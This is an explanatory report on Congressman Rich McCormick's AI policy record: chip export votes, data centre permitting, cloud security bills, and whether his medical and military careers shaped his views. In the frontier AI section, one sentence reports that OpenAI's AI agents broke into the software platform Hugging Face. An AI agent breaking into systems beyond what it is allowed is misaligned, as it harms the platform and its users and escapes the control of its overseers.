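All of these actions fit another principle, that the executive branch should decide which chips can be sold. The CLOUD AI Act would have reinforced limits that the Commerce Department had already chosen. H.R. 1486 would give the president new powers, and H.R. 7962 would change how federal departments settle their disagreements. Only the Overwatch Act would have let Congress overrule the executive branch. This principle is a guess, since McCormick has never put it this way, but it fits the votes better than a simple preference for looser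 or tighter controls.

### Data centres and electricity bills

On 24 February 2026 McCormick's subcommittee held a hearing on how to build more data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. He wanted faster permits for data centres and the power plants that supply them, but said, "I am not advocating that we eliminate all environmental review," before adding, "But we do need to change" (Davidson, 2026, *Lawmakers split on speeding up data center permitting*).

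He also warned, as critics of data centres often do, that households could end up subsidising industrial users. A data centre can use 10 to 50 times as much electricity per square foot as an ordinary building, and utilities usually spread the cost of new power lines and plants across all their customers. McCormick praised companies that pay for their own new power supply, according to Roll Call's *Trump touts push to contain AI energy costs*. A Google witness, Marsden Hanna, told the hearing that Google already paid for all its electricity and the extra equipment needed to deliver it.

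Emilia Sykes of Ohio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also wanted the jobs and investment that data centres could bring to her district, but with "strong guardrails" for communities before construction and more attention to effects on electricity prices, the environment and health. She described the Trump administration's approach as rapid expansion with few safeguards.

McCormick and Sykes agreed that households might pay too much, and disagreed mainly about what should come first. Faster permits could lower prices by adding supply, but only if new power plants open as quickly as new data centres. Democrats at the hearing wanted better data on costs. In June the full Science Committee voted 34 to 1 for a bill that would have NIST improve how data centres measure and report their energy and water use. The subcommittee can't do much about household electricity bills, because state regulators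 set most rates.

### Cloud security and frontier AI

On 26 October 2026 McCormick introduced the Common-Sense Cloud Security Act, which would direct NIST to update its cloud computing standards, according to Targeted News Service. The bill's connection to AI seems indirect. Companies run many AI systems on rented cloud servers, so better security there would help protect the models along with any other data on those servers.

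In July 2026 two of McCormick's colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main House proposal to regulate frontier AI, the most powerful models. They were Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had chaired the task force. The bill would require the companies that build these models to disclose their risks, undergo independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government.

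In September, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face, ten members wrote to House leaders to demand urgent legislation. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists Obernolte and Franklin, McCormick's partner in the letter against the diffusion rule, among the signers, but not McCormick. His absence is weak evidence of opposition, since only three Republicans signed. McCormick has no known public position on the FRONTIER Act or the other 2026 bills to regulate frontier developers.

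## Whether medicine and military service explain the AI positions

McCormick's fullest known statement of his views on AI is a talk he gave on 3 November 2025 at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. After opening remarks, he took questions from Jason Hsu, a Hudson fellow and former Taiwanese legislator, and from the audience. He mentioned his medical career once and his military career twice, but used neither to support a position on AI rules or chip exports.

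"I'm a physician by trade and a pilot before that," he told Hsu, and said he therefore liked the way technology and biology come together. This is the closest he has come to saying that his background shaped his interest in AI. He then compared AI with the brain but drew no conclusion about policy. Each part does one job very efficiently, he said, so a stroke takes away one function and leaves the others. The comparison is loose, since strokes often take away several functions at once and large AI models don't divide neatly into one part per task.

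He also described himself as a latecomer to technology who was "one of the last guys to get a cell phone" and resisted buying a computer. He said he now treats AI "like a PhD course". He recommended *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, and mentioned talking with Nvidia's Jensen Huang the week before. By his own account, then, he learned about AI while in Congress, from books and from people in the industry.

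The Federation of American Scientists also lists an interview with *National Defense* magazine that month, but it was probably the magazine's coverage of the Hudson talk. The quoted words, about China setting the industry standard if America doesn't, match the talk almost exactly, and according to the quotation, McCormick said them "during the event".

### AI in hospitals and on the battlefield

At Hudson, McCormick said Americans spend $5.7 trillion a year on health care and that AI could cut the cost while improving the care, "as long as we keep our regulatory burden out of there". He didn't say which costs AI would cut or which rules stood in the way.

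McCormick has made no known public statement on AI in diagnosis, hospital paperwork, emergency rooms or military medicine. The House AI Task Force's report covered medical AI and recommended, among other things, making such systems safe and transparent, according to the American College of Radiology (2024). But the report was the work of the whole panel, not McCormick alone.

He has said a little more about defence. When he co-sponsored the CLOUD AI Act in 2023, he said AI could "revolutionize how we defend our nation", according to his office. At Hudson he wanted to guard the technology behind cybersecurity and advanced weapons, perhaps even from some close allies. He claimed military expertise on one subject, the defence of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. "I'm a Marine, so I understand amphibious warfare very well," he said, arguing that Taiwan should become a "porcupine"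 too painful to invade. The claim is fair, because he flew helicopters built to carry Marines ashore, but that expertise supports arming Taiwan and has no bearing on which chips Nvidia may sell.

McCormick had opportunities to connect AI with his own work. In 2023 and 2024 he sat on the Armed Services subcommittee that handles cyber and information technology. At its July 2023 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), the AI ethicist Haniyeh Mahmoudian testified that AI could track troops' fatigue and injuries in real time and help prevent them. The House defence bill for fiscal 2027 later included McCormick's requirement that each service plan how to improve its members' health and physical performance. His office listed this and his other contributions to the bill in *Congressman McCormick's Contributions To The Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense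 Authorization Act* (2026) and *Congressman McCormick Helps Pass FY27 NDAA, Secures Key Georgia Priorities* (2026), but neither list includes a provision on AI.

He readily cites his career when he thinks it is relevant. In the first of those releases he wrote that "as a Marine and Navy veteran" he had seen why it matters where the military gets its medicines and how it maintains its aircraft. In *As a Marine, Abbey Gate wasn't a military disaster* (McCormick, 2026), on the bombing that killed 13 American service members during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, he described the lost limbs and brain injuries he saw in Kandahar. His Washington Examiner op-ed on AI doesn't refer to his career, apart from the "M.D." after his name, and relies on national security, markets and his conversation with Huang. Politicians don't always reveal what influences them, but he would probably have cited his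 career here if he thought it supported his case.

### Regulation in medicine and regulation of AI

There could still be an indirect link. McCormick distrusted regulation in medicine before he had any record on AI, and he might have applied the same attitude to AI.

In 2020 McCormick told ACEP Now that too much regulation had reduced doctors' pay and weakened their control over the relationship with their patients. He argued that less regulation would bring more competition. Two years later he told Dark that he didn't believe a government "makes better choices than people or doctors". He also said in *An Interview with Dr. Rich McCormick* (Moreno, 2022), a conversation for an emergency physicians' academy, that his military service had shown him that government programmes "often result in waste".

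During the 2024 campaign, ACEP Now asked McCormick about boarding, in which patients wait in the emergency department for a hospital bed to become free. "First of all, government is very bad at solving problems," he began. He blamed certificate-of-need laws, under which hospitals in Georgia and many other states need the state's permission to build or expand. He argued that without these laws, hospitals could compete and add capacity.

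That is a reasonable argument about beds. As an example, he pointed out that other Atlanta hospitals had become more crowded after AMC, one of the region's largest, closed. The example doesn't fit the argument well because a certificate law, which can stop a new hospital from opening, doesn't close existing ones.

His views on AI are similar, in that he expects rules in both fields to protect established players and keep newcomers out. In Route Fifty's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field* (2025), he defended the ban on enforcing state AI laws as helping "mom-and-pop shops" grow into giants. He said differing state rules would be "cross-contamination of law" and would leave companies in "regulatory purgatory". Doctors use the word "cross-contamination", but his argument was entirely about business. He expected the country to settle on national guardrails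 later.

There is no record of McCormick drawing the parallel himself. His remark at Hudson about health costs connects AI, medicine and regulation, but he was predicting what AI could do for health care, not saying that medicine had taught him how AI rules would fail. His examples of bad regulation that day were Europe's economy, the price of housing, and a stretch of road in his district, less than a mile long, that he said took an extra 18 months to repave.

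McCormick also told Hsu that America succeeds because people can compare "50 states doing it 50 different ways" and copy the best, whether the subject is "AI or energy". This is a good argument against his own position, because it is the usual case for letting states write their own AI laws. In the same talk, he was pleased that Georgia had "staved off state regulation" and warned that states could regulate too much.

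He came closest to the parallel in legislation 17 days after the Hudson talk. *Congressman Rich McCormick Introduces Medical Professional Access Act* (2025), a release from his office, describes a bill to let health workers under federal contract cross state lines in declared emergencies without waiting for a new licence. Here too he wanted federal law to override slow, varied state rules, but the release doesn't mention AI.

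Medicine also gave McCormick reasons to want more rules. He entered politics because he wanted a law against surprise medical bills. In the interview with Moreno he complained that patients couldn't afford insulin and that hospital corporations stopped doctors from doing the right thing, and he blamed government policies that favoured big companies. Someone with those views could easily support limits on how insurers use AI. Greg Murphy, a Republican colleague from North Carolina and a urologist, supports such limits. *Conaway and Murphy Introduce Bill to Protect Patients from AI-Assisted Insurance Denials* (2026), from the office of Herb Conaway, a Democratic doctor from New Jersey, describes their bill, which would require a doctor to review and approve any AI-assisted refusal to pay for care under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance programme for older people.

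### Other doctors in Congress

Several other doctors in Congress have made a connection between medicine and AI that McCormick hasn't. The best comparison is Ami Bera, a California Democrat who served on the same task force. According to FedScoop's *With worries about 'epidemic of loneliness,' Rep. Ami Bera shares hope*, he concentrated on health care because he thought he could make his "biggest contribution" there. He hoped AI would help doctors diagnose faster and relieve them of paperwork, leaving more time for patients.

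Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, has a background closer to McCormick's. She opened a hearing on AI in veterans' hospitals by speaking "as a physician and a 24-year Army veteran", according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. She listed better diagnosis and earlier treatment among the possible benefits, according to Vote Smart's copy of her statement.

Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican and anaesthesiologist, has been the most ambitious. He told the Washington Examiner (*Will AI destroy or enhance healthcare?*, 2026) that AI could be making most diagnoses within ten years, and that he was asking federal agencies to open their anonymised health records to AI systems. He expected insurers to use AI to refuse treatment, but thought patients could use it to challenge those refusals. Bera spoke to the same reporter about cancer research. The article doesn't quote McCormick.

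The GOP Doctors Caucus, a group of Republican members of Congress with medical backgrounds, met health AI companies in September 2025. Axios reported that McCormick was due to join the caucus when he entered Congress, but it is unclear whether he attended the meeting. The caucus's statement afterwards came from its co-chairs (GOP Doctors Caucus, 2025).

He has stayed active on health in other ways. LegiList shows the titles of 25 press releases from his office between October 2025 and June 2026. At least three are about medicine, including one on a new caucus for sickle cell disease. One is about AI and announces his data-centre hearing. He seems to treat medicine and AI as separate subjects.

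### Veterans and doctors on the AI Overwatch Act

The committee vote on the AI Overwatch Act is a rough test of this explanation. If military or medical experience led members to oppose the bill, other veterans and doctors should have opposed it too. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* named only the three members who took part without voting yes. Ronny Jackson and Bera, who both sit on the committee, were not among them, so each either voted yes or missed the vote.

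| Member | Background | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Mast (R), sponsor | Army veteran | Yes |
| Warren Davidson (R) | Army veteran | Yes |
| Ronny Jackson (R) | Navy veteran, emergency physician | Yes or absent |
| Ami Bera (D) | Doctor, AI task force member | Yes or absent |
| Darrell Issa (R) | Army veteran, businessman | Present |
| Andy Barr (R) | Lawyer | No |
| Rich McCormick (R) | Marine and Navy veteran, emergency physician | No |

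Jackson, a Texas Republican, is also an emergency physician and had a career as a Navy doctor, but he didn't vote no. Barr voted no without having served in the military or practised medicine. So a background like McCormick's was neither sufficient nor necessary for a no vote.

The comparison doesn't rule out that McCormick's background influenced him, since two doctors can take opposite lessons from the same work. And when 42 of 45 votes go the same way, there is almost no disagreement for the members' careers to explain.

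Veterans on the committee also drew different conclusions from the same worry about China. Davidson told colleagues that influencers working for foreign governments and corporate lobbyists had spread "lies and half-truths" about the bill. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), Mast told an audience at Hudson in June 2026 that advanced chips were the "keystone" of America's lead. He wanted to keep them from China, whereas McCormick had argued at Hudson seven months earlier that America would lose its lead if it sold too little.

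### Committees, industry and party

McCormick's committee work explains his interest in AI better than his earlier career does. He told the Hudson audience he was "almost positive" that he was the only member on both the task force and the cybersecurity panel. His office announced the CLOUD AI Act on 18 July 2023, the day of the Armed Services subcommittee's hearing on battlefield AI. One witness, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, recommended "limiting Chinese cloud services" as the next step after chip controls. The bill predated the hearing, but McCormick was plainly working among people with the same concern. He also submitted written questions after a 2024 hearing on the Pentagon's use of AI, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025).

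Military service may have mattered indirectly. Rep. Rich McCormick's office says he joined the Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles chip exports, because of his time abroad with the Marines and Navy. His seat there could explain why he dealt with the issue, but it doesn't explain his vote, because every member who voted on the Overwatch Act sat on the same committee.

McCormick's contact with industry fits the direction of his views more closely. He said he spoke with Huang in May 2025 and again that autumn, and wrote in the op-ed that Huang "echoed" what other technology executives had told him. At Hudson, Hsu asked whether America should get China "hooked" on its technology, and McCormick warned that the Chinese would come to dominate "if they're not reliant on our technologies at all". Nvidia and the White House made much the same argument for selling chips to China, and that argument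 is a better clue to his no vote two months later than his medical or military record.

That doesn't mean Huang persuaded him. McCormick already believed in free markets and may have sought out people who agreed with him. He claimed more credit than he gave Nvidia for the decision to drop the diffusion rule, saying "It was me" before conceding that it had been "a group effort". He also heard from both sides. Before the committee vote, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent the committee's Republicans a rebuttal of the arguments against the Overwatch Act, according to Axios.

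Loyalty to Trump might explain the vote. Many of his supporters saw the bill as an attack on his authority, and both members who voted no had reason to want his goodwill. Barr was running for the Senate in Kentucky, and McCormick is considering a run in Georgia in 2028. Party alone doesn't explain the vote, since most of the committee's Republicans supported the bill.
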